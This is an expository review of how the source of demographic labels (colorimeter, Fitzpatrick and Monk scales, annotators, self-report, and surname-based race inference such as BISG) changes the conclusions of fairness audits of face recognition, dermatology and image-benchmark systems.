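Howard and colleagues ran a simulation to test how poor skin tone readings could affect an audit. Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score, which should be high when both show the same person. The researchers generated a score for each of the 345 volunteers. It started at 0.8 and changed by 0.01 with gender, with each standard deviation of age, and with each standard deviation of colorimeter lightness. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, and did not use race in calculating the scores.

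Next, the researchers analysed the scores as if they were auditors who did not know how the scores had been produced. They used a regression that could explain the scores by gender, age, lightness and race, and a standard procedure added and removed these factors to find the best balance between a close fit and a simple model. They repeated this 1,000 times, each time drawing 345 volunteers at random, with repeats allowed, and adding new noise. They then did the same with lightness from the photographs, while the scores still depended on the colorimeter readings.

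| Source of the auditor's lightness data | Models that included lightness | Models that included race | Estimated effect of lightness (true value 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% | about 0.01 |
| Photographs from many cameras and dates | 29.2% | 99.6% | 0.003 |

With the colorimeter, the auditor nearly always finds that lightness matters. The selection procedure keeps race 16.5% of the time, close to the roughly 16% expected for a factor with no effect. With photographs, the auditor almost always concludes that race matters and usually misses lightness.

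This happens because self-reported race predicted a volunteer's real skin tone better than the photographs did. Race explained 72% of the variation in colorimeter lightness, while the photographs, with a correlation of 0.45, explained only about 20%. The scores depended on real lightness, so the regression attributed part of that effect to race, which weakened the estimated lightness effect and produced a false race effect.

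An auditor with the photographic data would report a racial gap and conclude that skin tone does not explain it. Developers might then look for the cause in the training data when they should look at cameras and exposure. The simulation is direct evidence that a labelling method can change an audit's conclusion, although its scores were invented and designed to depend on lightness. It also included only Black and white volunteers, whose skin tones differ a lot on average. In a more varied group, race would probably be a weaker guide to skin tone, and the analysis would attribute less of skin tone's effect to race.

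Studies of real face recognition systems have reached different conclusions about the role of skin tone in errors. In one described by Howard and colleagues, the software failed to match two pictures of the same person more often when that person was Black, and skin reflectance explained this better than race did. That study corrected its photographs against a grey background. In another, the software confused two different people more often when both were Black, and skin tone estimated from the images did not explain the difference. Noisy skin tone labels could have hidden an effect in the second study, but the two kinds of error may also have different causes.

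### Fitzpatrick, Monk and Pantone

Howard and colleagues also used a questionnaire, which doesn't depend on a camera, to ask each volunteer for a Fitzpatrick type. Volunteers chose one of six descriptions, from skin that always burns and never tans to deeply pigmented skin that never burns. The answers explained 48% of the variation in colorimeter lightness, compared with 72% for self-reported race and 77% for both together. The Fitzpatrick types explained this much mainly because Black volunteers most often chose type VI and white volunteers type III. Within each group, the types correlated only weakly with measured lightness (rank correlation 0.23). Howard and colleagues advise against using the scale to evaluate computer vision at all.

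Weir and colleagues compared three scales with a colorimeter on the same patients. A dermatologist set each patient's Fitzpatrick type from a question about burning and tanning. Two raters then judged each patch of skin in person with the Monk scale and with the Pantone SkinTone Guide, a commercial set of 138 swatches that vary in lightness and undertone. Pantone can in principle record finer differences, but the raters agreed much less on Pantone swatches than on Monk shades. Their agreement was measured by a kappa that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, with partial credit for near misses. It was 0.75 for Monk, 0.45 for Pantone's depth of pigment and 0.37 for Pantone's undertone.

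The team also plotted the colorimeter readings and checked how tightly each scale's categories clustered. On an index where lower values mean tighter and better separated groups, Monk scored 2.70, Pantone 7.59 and Fitzpatrick 10.59. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Fitzpatrick, because each patient had one Fitzpatrick type for the whole body, while raters gave each patch its own Monk and Pantone labels. A patient's sole and sunburnt forearm could therefore have the same Fitzpatrick type but different Monk shades. A second index was close to zero for all three scales, so a typical patch was about as close to a neighbouring category as to its own.

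Converting between scales causes further disagreement. In *The CHROMA-FIT Dataset* (2024), Pangelinan, Merino and colleagues publicly released photographs and colorimeter readings of 209 people so that others could check labelling methods against measured skin colour. They calculated each person's tone on the Monk scale and on a six-tone scale modelled on Fitzpatrick's. Nearly everyone fell between Monk shades 3 and 8, and those six shades covered the whole six-tone scale. Example participants with tones II and III on the six-tone scale both had Monk shade 5. The two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.84, which is high but still allows many people to change groups. An auditor who splits people into "lighter" and "darker" at the middle of each scale may therefore put different people in each group depending on the scale.

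Critics also fault the Fitzpatrick scale's coverage. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites evidence that people, especially those with darker skin, see it as less inclusive than other scales, and that it misses differences in hue. The Monk scale addresses much of this criticism, but its designers have not published how they chose its ten colours. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) used 2,517 colorimeter readings of faces to build an alternative scale of ten colours evenly spaced in lightness. More than 1,700 volunteers picked their own skin tone on each scale. The new scale gave more consistent results, and the colours volunteers chose on it were closer to their measured skin tone.

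The laboratory's scale did better partly because the laboratory tested it on volunteers much like those whose skin it had used to design the scale. The Monk scale is also meant to capture perceived tone, not to match colorimeter readings.

### Patients and annotators at opposite ends

*Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025) compared how 90 surgical patients at a San Francisco veterans' hospital rated their own skin tone with how three annotators rated it. Patients used printed copies of the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. The annotators rated cropped photographs of each patient's forehead and cheeks, scoring every image three times on each scale without knowing what the patient had chosen.

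Each annotator was consistent from one rating to the next. They also mostly agreed on the order of the patients from lightest to darkest, with agreement of 0.90 on the Fitzpatrick scale and 0.85 on the Monk scale, where 1 means the same order. They agreed less on the exact category. On the Fitzpatrick scale, kappa was 0.63 for one pair of annotators but 0.39 and 0.29 for the pairs that included the third. An auditor would get similar groups from each annotator when comparing the lightest third of patients with the darkest third, but might not when using a fixed cut-off, such as type IV and above.

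Annotators tended to give darker ratings than patients who had chosen light tones for themselves, and lighter ratings than patients who had chosen dark ones. Cu and colleagues think annotators may favour the middle of a scale. But part of the pattern would appear even with accurate annotators if patients sometimes chose the wrong shade at random. Some of those who picked the darkest shades would have gone too dark, and almost anyone else would rate them lighter.

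In a regression by Cu and colleagues, the annotator's rating minus the patient's own rating appears to have fallen by 0.82 of a Monk shade for each shade darker that patients rated themselves. If so, annotators did rate darker patients as darker, but by only about a fifth of a shade for each shade of self-report, although Cu and colleagues describe darker self-reports as going with lighter annotator scores.

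The patients had no mirror, so some may have judged their hands while the annotators judged their faces. The lighting varied between wards, and the group was 77% male, with a median age of 72 and only 10% Black patients. Cu and colleagues did not run an audit with the two sets of labels. But if annotators do place people too close to the middle of the skin tone scale, an audit that uses their labels will group lighter and darker people together and probably understate any gap between them.

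### What changes an annotator's choice

Annotators can disagree even under good conditions. Krishnapriya and colleagues had their six raters label colour-corrected pictures in the same laboratory, with two example faces on screen for each tone. All six chose the same tone for 2.5% of the images. Their highest and lowest ratings were at most one tone apart for 52% of the images and at most two apart for 86%. This measure of agreement is strict because one unusual rating can widen the range.

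In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people in the United States rate skin tone in either faces or close-ups of skin conditions, using the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, with the shades running from light to dark or from dark to light. Each person marked the lightest and darkest tones that seemed plausible, which recorded how unsure they were. People agreed more about faces than about skin close-ups, and tended to be more certain when the scale began at the dark end. Neither the choice of scale nor the rater's own skin tone had a significant effect on agreement, but 78% of the raters were white, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of rater skin tone.

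Higher agreement about faces may not mean higher accuracy. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a face also gives clues about race, and that raters who share assumptions about how light or dark a racial group is will agree for that reason. Krishnapriya and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own raters, who may have noticed that all the men were African-American.

Cook and colleagues tested this more directly by having 1,523 raters judge photographs of eight people taken with three cameras. The eight were Black and white, male and female, and had skin that a colorimeter measured as either unusually light or unusually dark. The raters partly corrected for differences between cameras, but their ratings also depended on race. Weir and colleagues, describing these results, say that both the rater's race and the photographed person's race affected the ratings, even at the same measured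 lightness.

If raters see Black faces as darker than they are, their skin tone labels partly reflect race. An audit using those labels could attribute a racial gap to skin tone. The reverse happened in Howard and colleagues' simulation, where noise in the photographs made a skin tone effect look racial. Averaging labels from more annotators reduces random errors but not a bias the annotators share.

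Skin tone ratings also vary with the annotators' location. Schumann and colleagues had five professional photographers in the United States and five in India rate the same people on the Monk scale. In one example, the Indian photographers mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and the American ones shades 5 to 7. Such differences were significant for only three images, but ratings also differed by region in a larger test with paid annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Schumann and colleagues suggest using annotators from the region where the system will operate, if the auditor knows it.

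Lighting also shifts ratings in a consistent direction. In Weir and colleagues' study, one rater judged patients in person and then from whole-body photographs at least four weeks later. Compared with the in-person ratings, ratings from photographs in ordinary white light were on average 0.7 of a Monk shade lighter, and those from photographs taken with filters that remove glare were 0.15 of a shade darker.

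Many published studies give too little detail for readers to judge such effects. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone, and only nine described the labelling process, the spread of skin tones and the level of disagreement. Four papers used racial terms such as "Asian" as skin tone categories.

### Trained crowds compared with an expert

The strongest evidence that annotation can work comes from Schumann and colleagues. They collected 1,515 photographs of 19 people who together covered the whole Monk scale, each in a range of poses and lighting. Ellis Monk, the scale's designer, approved the correct shade for each person. Five trained annotators in each of the five countries then rated every image, and the researchers took the median of the 25 ratings. For 18 of the 19 people, the median was within one shade of Monk's label. The average distance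 was 0.78 of a shade for both well-lit and poorly lit pictures.

These results show that skin tone can be labelled consistently from photographs when each label combines the ratings of many trained annotators. They give less support for using a single annotator, or the three per image that Schumann and colleagues describe as usual practice. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten ratings for a difficult image, with at least two annotators in each of five regions, and think five ratings are probably enough for a good image. The experiment does not separate the effect of training from that of combining 25 ratings. It also measures agreement with Monk's judgement of perceived tone, not with measured melanin.

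Weir and colleagues found weaker agreement when they gave a crowd a harder task. Users of a phone app, many of them medical students, took a short tutorial and then guessed patients' Fitzpatrick types from close-ups of skin lesions. This was hard because Fitzpatrick type is based on how skin reacts to the sun, which users had to infer from the image. Their majority answer matched the clinic's type for 55.8% of lesions, with a kappa of 0.66. It matched for 80% of type VI lesions and 74% of type I, but only 36% of type IV. The types at the ends of the scale are easier partly because a guess can be wrong in only one direction.

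How well annotators seem to agree depends on the measure. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had one expert label 3,564 people on the Monk scale and two others check 1,000 of them. The annotators chose exactly the same shade 38.8% of the time and were within one shade 88% of the time. Yet they scored 0.935 on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, while Cu and colleagues' annotators scored only 0.41. Alpha compares disagreement with the amount of variation between the people. Matias and colleagues had chosen 100 people from each of the ten shades, whereas Cu and colleagues' patients were mostly light-skinned, so the same amount of disagreement lowered their score more.

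How much a one-shade error matters depends on how the auditor groups people. Suppose people are spread evenly over the ten shades, and one annotator is always right. A second annotator disagrees with the first as often as Matias and colleagues observed. The second annotator's errors are equally often lighter and darker, never exceed two shades, and are unrelated to the audit's outcome. An auditor who used the second annotator's labels and merged shades 1 to 5 and 6 to 10 would put about 7% of each group in the wrong one. By the multiplier for two groups, a 10-point gap would shrink to about 8.5 points. An auditor who reported all ten shades separately would have the wrong label for six people in ten. In practice, more people have middling tones than this example assumes, so the two-group audit would misplace more of them.

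### Models as annotators

Labels from a model are cheap and repeatable, and the newest models are much better than earlier software that used average pixel colours. Matias and colleagues found that earlier methods did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. They attribute part of the earlier optimism to tests in which the same person appeared in both the training and the test pictures, so that a model could recognise the person instead of estimating their skin tone. Their own model uses the whole picture and was tested on people who were not in its training pictures. It was within one shade about 90% of the time when every shade counted equally, compared with 28% for random guessing.

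That is about as close as the human annotators came to one another, but the model learned from one expert's labels. If that expert tends to see some faces as darker than they are, the model will probably do the same, and running it again will not reveal the problem.

General-purpose models can label skin tone from written instructions, without special training. Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026), in *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign a Fitzpatrick type to the skin in journal illustrations. In pilot tests, the model tended to choose types in the middle of the scale, as Cu and colleagues' annotators did, and it labelled skin too dark under the warm light of operating theatres. The researchers rewrote the instructions to counter both tendencies.

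With the final instructions, the model matched a dermatologist exactly on 45.7% of 129 images and was within one type on 90.7%. On average, it rated skin 0.39 types darker than the dermatologist did. When the researchers merged the six types into light, medium and dark, agreement rose to 67.4%, but kappa was only 0.22 because most of the images showed light skin, so the model would often have matched by chance. When they ran 200 images through the model again with the same instructions, it gave the same type for 69.4% of them and never switched an image between light and dark.

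Despite these errors, the main conclusion of their audit appears sound. Of 2,025 illustrations that showed skin, 4.84% showed dark skin, whereas 12.6% of US adults in a national survey had dark skin. Without the researchers' review of the 286 images on which the model was least confident or gave no valid type, the figure would have been 4.35%. In the test images, the model classed 4.7% as dark and the dermatologist classed 3.1%, so the dermatologist's labels would probably make the shortage look worse. The errors are small compared with the gap between 4.84% and 12.6%. Findings about smaller groups of images are less secure, since only about 98 illustrations showed dark skin.

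### Audits with more than one set of labels

Krishnapriya and colleagues used their two sets of labels to test whether darker skin makes face recognition software more likely to confuse two people. They took 500 pairs of photographs of different men that the software had scored as moderately similar, and 500 pairs from the most similar end, where mistaken matches occur. If darker skin caused such mistakes, the most similar pairs should include more dark-skinned men. They did not, by either the human or the automated ratings. The automated ratings were about a tone lighter for both sets of pairs, so the difference did not affect the comparison.

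The agreement between the two analyses is reassuring, but the test was narrow. Every man in it was African-American, so race could not serve as a proxy for skin tone as it did in the simulation. The human ratings also varied little, averaging 5.2 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.65. An effect of skin tone is hard to detect among people with mostly similar skin tones, whatever the source of the labels.

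Weir and colleagues found that the choice of skin tone scale affected how large the differences between groups appeared. They ran a melanoma classifier, the winner of a 2020 international competition, on images of 587 benign lesions, where a higher risk score makes a false alarm more likely. Scores were similar across Fitzpatrick types except type VI, and across Monk shades except 8 and 9, which had higher average scores. To compare two groups, the researchers calculated the share of each group's lesions that fell below each score and took the largest gap between those shares. This gap grew more steeply with the distance between groups on the Monk scale than on the Fitzpatrick scale.

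A difference appears at the dark end of both scales, and it looks sharper on the Monk scale. One reason may be that the Monk labels describe the skin around the lesion, while a Fitzpatrick type describes the whole patient. Splitting the Monk scale into lighter and darker halves could have hidden much of the effect, since only 38 of the 152 lesions at shade 6 or above were at shade 8 or 9.

There are too few lesions at the dark end of the Monk scale to settle which scale is better at finding such differences. Shade 8 had 27 lesions and shade 9 had 11. Each patient could contribute up to 13 lesions, so one person could have supplied all 11. Small groups also inflate the researchers' measure. Even if the scores had nothing to do with skin tone, chance would make the 53 lesions at shade 1 and the 11 at shade 9 differ by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Fitzpatrick types I and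 VI, with 92 and 99 lesions, the average difference would be about 0.13. Chance would therefore produce some of the steeper rise on the Monk scale.

All the lesions were benign, because dermatologists had already examined the patients and removed any suspicious lesions for testing. The comparison can therefore detect a difference in false alarms but not in missed melanomas, the more dangerous error.

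## Self-reported and perceived labels in image benchmarks

Auditors can check a skin tone label with a colorimeter, but they have no instrument for checking a gender or race label. An image benchmark is a fixed set of pictures on which auditors test many systems. Its group labels come from the people pictured, from observers or from files. Most benchmark developers took their pictures from the web and could not ask the people in them for labels.

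### How the main benchmarks label people

Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. Data vendors paid people to submit pictures of themselves and state their pronouns, ancestry and age. The researchers asked for pronouns because people usually make them public, while gender identity can be sensitive. They asked for ancestry by world region because racial categories differ between countries.

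Casual Conversations combines self-reported labels with annotators' judgements. FACET, a benchmark from Meta, relies entirely on annotators (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). Trained annotators labelled 50,000 people in 32,000 images, recording whether each person's attributes seemed stereotypically female, stereotypically male or outside the gender binary. FACET has no race label, partly because its developers do not think an observer can reliably see race.

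FairFace contains 108,501 faces from the photo site Flickr. Crowd workers sorted them into seven racial groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo, who created the dataset, then trained a model on these labels and rechecked the faces on which the model and the workers disagreed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, uses recorded labels. Its 2019 study of demographic effects, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, used police mugshots with a recorded race. The study's visa, border and immigration photographs came with a country of birth, which the researchers treated as a rough proxy for race in 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

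| Benchmark | Gender | Race or ancestry | Age | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Self-reported pronouns | Self-reported ancestry | Self-reported | Self-reported, six colours |
| Casual Conversations | Self-reported | None | Self-reported | Perceived |
| FACET | Perceived | None | Perceived | Perceived |
| FairFace | Perceived | Perceived | Perceived | None |
| NIST (2019) | Recorded sex | Recorded race or country of birth | Recorded | None |

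Perceived labels can spread from one dataset to another. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) used self-reported race for one set of faces. The second set had no race labels, so the researchers predicted them with a model trained on FairFace. The racial groups in the second set therefore depend on how crowd workers judged the race of people in unrelated Flickr photos.

### How reliable FHIBE's self-reports are

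Self-reported labels are accurate only if the person pictured supplied them. In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain that Sony accepted pronouns and age as reported because nobody could validate them. Some participants also seem to have submitted pictures of other people. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 people. If the rate is similar among the people Sony didn't check, more than 50 of them may have labels that a stranger made up, although some of the online pictures may have been the participants' own.

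These errors may not be random. Vendors paid more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, which gave dishonest participants a reason to say they belonged to those groups. The images Sony removed were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. Results for older people are therefore less reliable than results by pronoun, especially because some tests included few older people. The face verification test had only 57 people aged 60 or over.

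Self-reported skin tone is even less reliable. Participants picked the colour closest to their skin as it appeared in each picture. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares these choices with labels from Sony's own specialists on 500 images. Agreement was 0.53 for one vendor and 0.48 for the other, where 1 means identical labels, the lowest of any attribute checked.

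### Findings that may not need self-reported labels

Xiang and colleagues tested openly available models on FHIBE and on older benchmarks. In this table, "women" and "men" follow each benchmark's own gender labels. The scores are average recall, which is the share of faces or people a model finds, averaged over increasingly strict standards for locating them precisely.

| Benchmark | Gender label | Face detection with MTCNN: women / men | Person detection with DETR: women / men |
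|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Perceived | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| WIDER FACE | Perceived | 0.64 / 0.56 | not tested |
| MIAP | Perceived | not tested | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| FACET | Perceived | not tested | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| FHIBE | Self-reported | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.97 |

The face detector does better on women with both kinds of label. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found a gap in the same direction with perceived gender in 19 of 24 combinations of dataset and model. For one detector, Xiang and colleagues traced part of the gap to baldness, which makes faces harder to detect. Observers can see baldness, so this finding would probably hold with perceived labels.

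A difference between two benchmarks is poor evidence about the effect of label source. In person detection, for example, COCO and MIAP both use perceived gender, but the detector does better on men in one and on women in the other. The pictures must account for at least some of that difference.

The same problem applies to skin tone, where the gap reversed between the two benchmarks. On FACET, DETR scored 0.83 for people with the lightest skin and 0.81 for those with the darkest. On FHIBE, it scored 0.94 for the lightest and 0.97 for the darkest. The benchmarks differ in who judged skin tone and on which scale, but also in their pictures. Xiang and colleagues examined another detector, Faster R-CNN, and found no significant skin tone gap among FHIBE pictures where most of the body was visible. They conclude that hidden body parts probably caused most of the disparity.

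The gender gap in face verification, where software decides whether two pictures show the same person, was much larger. The researchers set each system to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people, then measured how many pairs showing the same person it accepted. FaceNet accepted 60% of these pairs for people who use "she" and 82% for people who use "he". The figures were 87% and 98% for ArcFace, and 97% and 99% for CurricularFace. If annotators had randomly mislabelled 2% of each group, the measured gap would be 0.96 times its true size, and FaceNet's 22-point gap would shrink to about 21.

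However, the labelling errors might not be random. Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to more varied hairstyles among people who use "she". Annotators may also misread people with unusual hairstyles more often, which would make their errors differential.

### A finding that does need them

Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. For example, MTCNN's median score was 12% lower for people of African ancestry with the lightest skin tone than for people of Asian ancestry with the second lightest. This gap would have been hard to find using annotators' labels, because annotators who guess race partly from skin colour tend not to put very light-skinned people in the African group.

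The result needs some caution because dividing people into more and smaller groups tends to widen the gap between the best and worst results. Xiang and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only groups of at least ten people and statistically significant differences. They could not rule out errors in the skin tone labels. Someone of East African ancestry whose label is "very light" may have light skin, but may also have picked the wrong colour or submitted an overexposed picture, which could also make the face harder to detect.

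### Misgendering and circular accuracy

A system misgenders someone when it describes them with a gender that is not theirs. Only the person can say what their gender is, so an audit of misgendering needs self-reported labels.

Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, which matches pictures to text, with 16 descriptions, some of which didn't specify gender. It chose a description without a specified gender for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she". Its gender errors depended heavily on hair, and it often misgendered people who use "he" and have long hair. The researchers also asked BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, why each person was likeable. Some answers mentioned the person's gender, and they got it wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

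Both models are several years old. The newer models in Elobaid's tests rarely misclassify the self-reported gender of people in the original Casual Conversations videos. With so few errors left, it matters more who is misclassified, and perceived labels can hide those people.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people who identify as women and 1,000 who identify as men. Annotators label 40 of the women as men and everyone else correctly. A classifier labels 60 of the women as men, including 30 of the 40 the annotators mislabeled, and labels all the men correctly. Its true error rate is 6% for women and 0% for men.

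An auditor using the perceived labels counts 960 women. The classifier classifies 30 of them as men, so its measured error rate for women is 3.1%. The 30 women whom both the annotators and the classifier misread now count as men whom the classifier got right. The other 10 women whom the annotators misread count as men whom the classifier got wrong, so the measured error rate for men is 10 in 1,040, or 1.0%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to about 2.

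The women's measured error rate is

(e − s) / (1 − a)

where e is the share of women the classifier misreads, a is the share the annotators misread, and s is the share both misread. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, s would be 0.06 × 0.04, or 0.24%, and the formula would give 6%, the true rate. The measured rate falls when annotators and the classifier misread the same people, which is likely if both rely on hair and clothes. In the extreme case, the classifier misreads only women whom the annotators also misread, and its measured error rate for women is zero.

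In a gender classification audit, a wrong perceived label is worse than ordinary mislabelling because the label both assigns the person to a group and is treated as the correct answer. In a face detection audit, a wrong gender label puts the person in the wrong group but doesn't change whether the software found the face.

*VisoGender* (2023) tests whether models match the right pronoun to a person in a picture. Its labels are based on annotators' impressions, and the paper acknowledges that the pronouns each person uses are unknown. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with the annotators' impressions.

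Checking perceived labels with software can be circular. For *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), a set of 16,256 pictures for testing face detection, one person labeled the ethnicity and sex of every face. The researchers then tested whether an algorithm could predict these labels from a face recognition model's representation of each face. It usually could, which they take as a hint that the labels are consistent. But an annotator who consistently followed stereotypes would also produce predictable labels. The annotator had also discarded any picture with an unclear face, which probably removed many of the people whom observers misread.

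Developers of large datasets now leave the labelling to models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes gender labels for people in about 400 million web images. Three vision-language models labelled a sample, and the researchers trained a classifier on the cases where all three agreed, then used it to label the rest. Requiring agreement removes errors that only one model makes but keeps any stereotype the three share. An audit that scores a similar model against these labels could miss errors that all the models make.

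A search of recent papers found no study that scores the same model on the same images using both self-reported and perceived gender or race labels. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the Chicago Face Database instead of FairFace partly because the 597 people in it reported their own race and gender, but it does not compare the two kinds of label. The database would suit such a test because it also includes raters' judgments of each face's race and gender. Without that test, the size of the circularity effect in real audits is unknown.

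### Transgender and non-binary people

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019), the test of commercial face services mentioned in the first section, used people's own descriptions of their gender. It tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram portraits that people had tagged with a gender, such as "transman" or "nonbinary". CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019) reports that the services were right about 98% of the time for women and men who were not transgender, but wrong more than a third of the time for transgender people. None could label non-binary people, because their only possible answers were "male" and "female".

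These figures describe services from 2019 and people who chose to post their gender publicly, so they may not apply to transgender people in general. However, some companies still label gender. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that Clarifai's and Amazon's software gave faces gendered labels, and that some pictures received both "Man" and "Woman".

Perceived labels cannot fill this gap. MIAP, a set of 100,000 relabelled web images, has no non-binary category because, as *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) argues, nobody can label gender identity from an image. FACET's option for attributes outside the gender binary records how someone looks, so it may include people who are not non-binary and miss many who are.

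FHIBE only partly solves the problem. Participants could choose "they" or "ze", but the benchmark results cover only "she" and "he". Based on the published counts, at least 79 of the 10,941 appearances of people in the images fall outside both groups, which is too few for reliable comparisons. FHIBE also does not record whether someone is transgender, so an auditor can count how often a model misgenders people in the dataset but cannot tell whether it misgenders transgender people more often.

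More detailed labels would carry a risk for the people who supply them. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* warns that even pronouns could expose participants to discrimination in some jurisdictions.

### When the observer's view is the right label

*Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) is an example of an audit that needs perceived labels, although it concerns police officers and not AI. It compares how state patrols in three US states treated the same driver at stops where officers recorded the driver's race differently. The same driver was more likely to be searched or arrested when officers perceived them as Hispanic than as white. Self-reported race could not have shown this difference, because a driver's own answer would normally be the same at every stop.

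The test covers only drivers whose race was perceived inconsistently by officers. Some officers may also have decided on the driver's race after the search, so the search could have influenced the label.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* justifies its perceived labels in a similar way. It tests whether software works differently for people who present their gender differently, and a detector receives only the image. This argument is sound for face detection, where a person's identity can affect the result only through their appearance. It does not apply to audits of gender classifiers, where the correct output is the person's gender.

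Even then, a human observer's category only approximates what the software responds to. Two people whom an annotator would put in the same group may differ considerably in features that affect a model's output, such as skin colour, which can be measured.

### Skin hue

Every skin tone scale discussed so far runs mainly from light to dark. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), Thong, Joniak and Xiang add hue, which runs from red to yellow. They calculate a hue angle from a, which rises as a colour gets redder, and b, the yellowness value also used in the individual typology angle.

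hue angle = arctan(b / a) × 180/π

Skin with a = 15 and b = 15 has a hue angle of 45°. Skin with a = 10 and b = 20 has an angle of about 63°. The researchers call skin red below 55° and yellow above it, so these two skin tones fall into different groups even if they are equally light.

Thong and colleagues measured skin color in two widely used face datasets. Pictures of people with dark, yellow skin made up only 6.3% of CelebAMask-HQ and 4.7% of FFHQ, while pictures of people with light, red skin made up about half of each. These labels are computed from pixels, so warm lighting can make the same person's skin look yellower.

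They then tested software that Twitter once used to crop pictures. In 22,500 comparisons, they showed it two faces from the Chicago Face Database and recorded which one it kept. It kept the face with light skin over the one with dark skin about 61% of the time, and the face with red skin over the one with yellow skin about 58% of the time. An audit that used only a light-to-dark scale would have missed the difference between red and yellow skin.

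The hue results for face verification are less convincing. Three systems were about 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate for red skin than for yellow, but the test had only 1,000 pairs of pictures, so chance could explain differences that small.

Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make the faces in CelebAMask-HQ redder, yellower, lighter or darker, and compared each edited face with an unedited copy from the same generator. Making the skin redder lowered Microsoft's accuracy at recognising that a face was not smiling from 80.8% to 69.8%, while making it yellower raised accuracy to 87.2%. Amazon's accuracy changed in the same directions.

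Hue had little effect on gender classification, but lightness had some. Lighter skin made the systems more likely to classify men as women, and lowered Amazon's accuracy for men from 94.8% to 90.7%. Darker skin lowered accuracy for women by at most about 2 percentage points on any system. This drop is in the same direction as the errors in Gender Shades, but it is far too small to explain them.

The generator sometimes changed the background or where a person was looking, which could have affected the answers. But like other tests of behavioural consistency, the method does not need anyone to label the people in the pictures by group.

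## Linked records: inferred, recorded and self-reported race compared

Administrative records allow a direct comparison of label sources, which image benchmarks still lack. Researchers take records in which people reported their own race, infer the same people's race from names and addresses as an auditor would, and measure the gap between racial groups with each set of labels.

Few files let researchers compare inferred race with self-reported race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles voters, notes that the vast majority of US states do not ask for race when people register to vote, so it had to infer the race of the voters it studied. North Carolina does ask, and researchers often use its public voter file to test inferred labels.

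### How BISG and BIFSG infer race

BISG stands for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. For someone with surname s in place g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)], summed over all races r′

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r in the country who live in that place. Both usually come from the US census. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

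Suppose a country has 40 million Black people, 200 million white people and nobody else, and 40% of the people with the invented surname Tarrow are Black. One Tarrow lives in a neighbourhood of 1,000 Black and 3,000 white residents. That neighbourhood contains 25 of every million Black people in the country and 15 of every million white people. The probability that this Tarrow is Black is

(0.4 × 25) / (0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15) = 10/19, or 53%

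The address raises the probability of being Black from 40% to 53%, even though three-quarters of the neighbours are white, because the neighbourhood is a quarter Black and the country is only one-sixth Black. Auditors often give each person the most probable label, a rule called maximum classification. This rule would label every Tarrow in the neighbourhood Black, and 47% of those labels would be wrong.

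BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each term by P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have first name f. If this Tarrow's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the calculation becomes 20/29, or 69%.

Both methods assume that, among people of the same race, surname, first name and address are unrelated. This assumption often fails because relatives who share a surname may live near one another. If most of the neighbourhood's Tarrows belonged to one large white family, 53% would be far too high. In *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), Greengard and Gelman reduce the problem by using state voter files to count the people with each surname in each place.

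Surnames are especially weak evidence of race for Black Americans. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, a study of small business loans, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) report that only one of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, Jackson, belongs mostly to Black people (53%). First names separate Black people from others better, but the usual list has only 4,250 names. Greenwald and colleagues looked up seven distinctively Black first names, including Deshawn and Shanice, and found two on the list. BIFSG has no first-name information for people whose names are missing from it.

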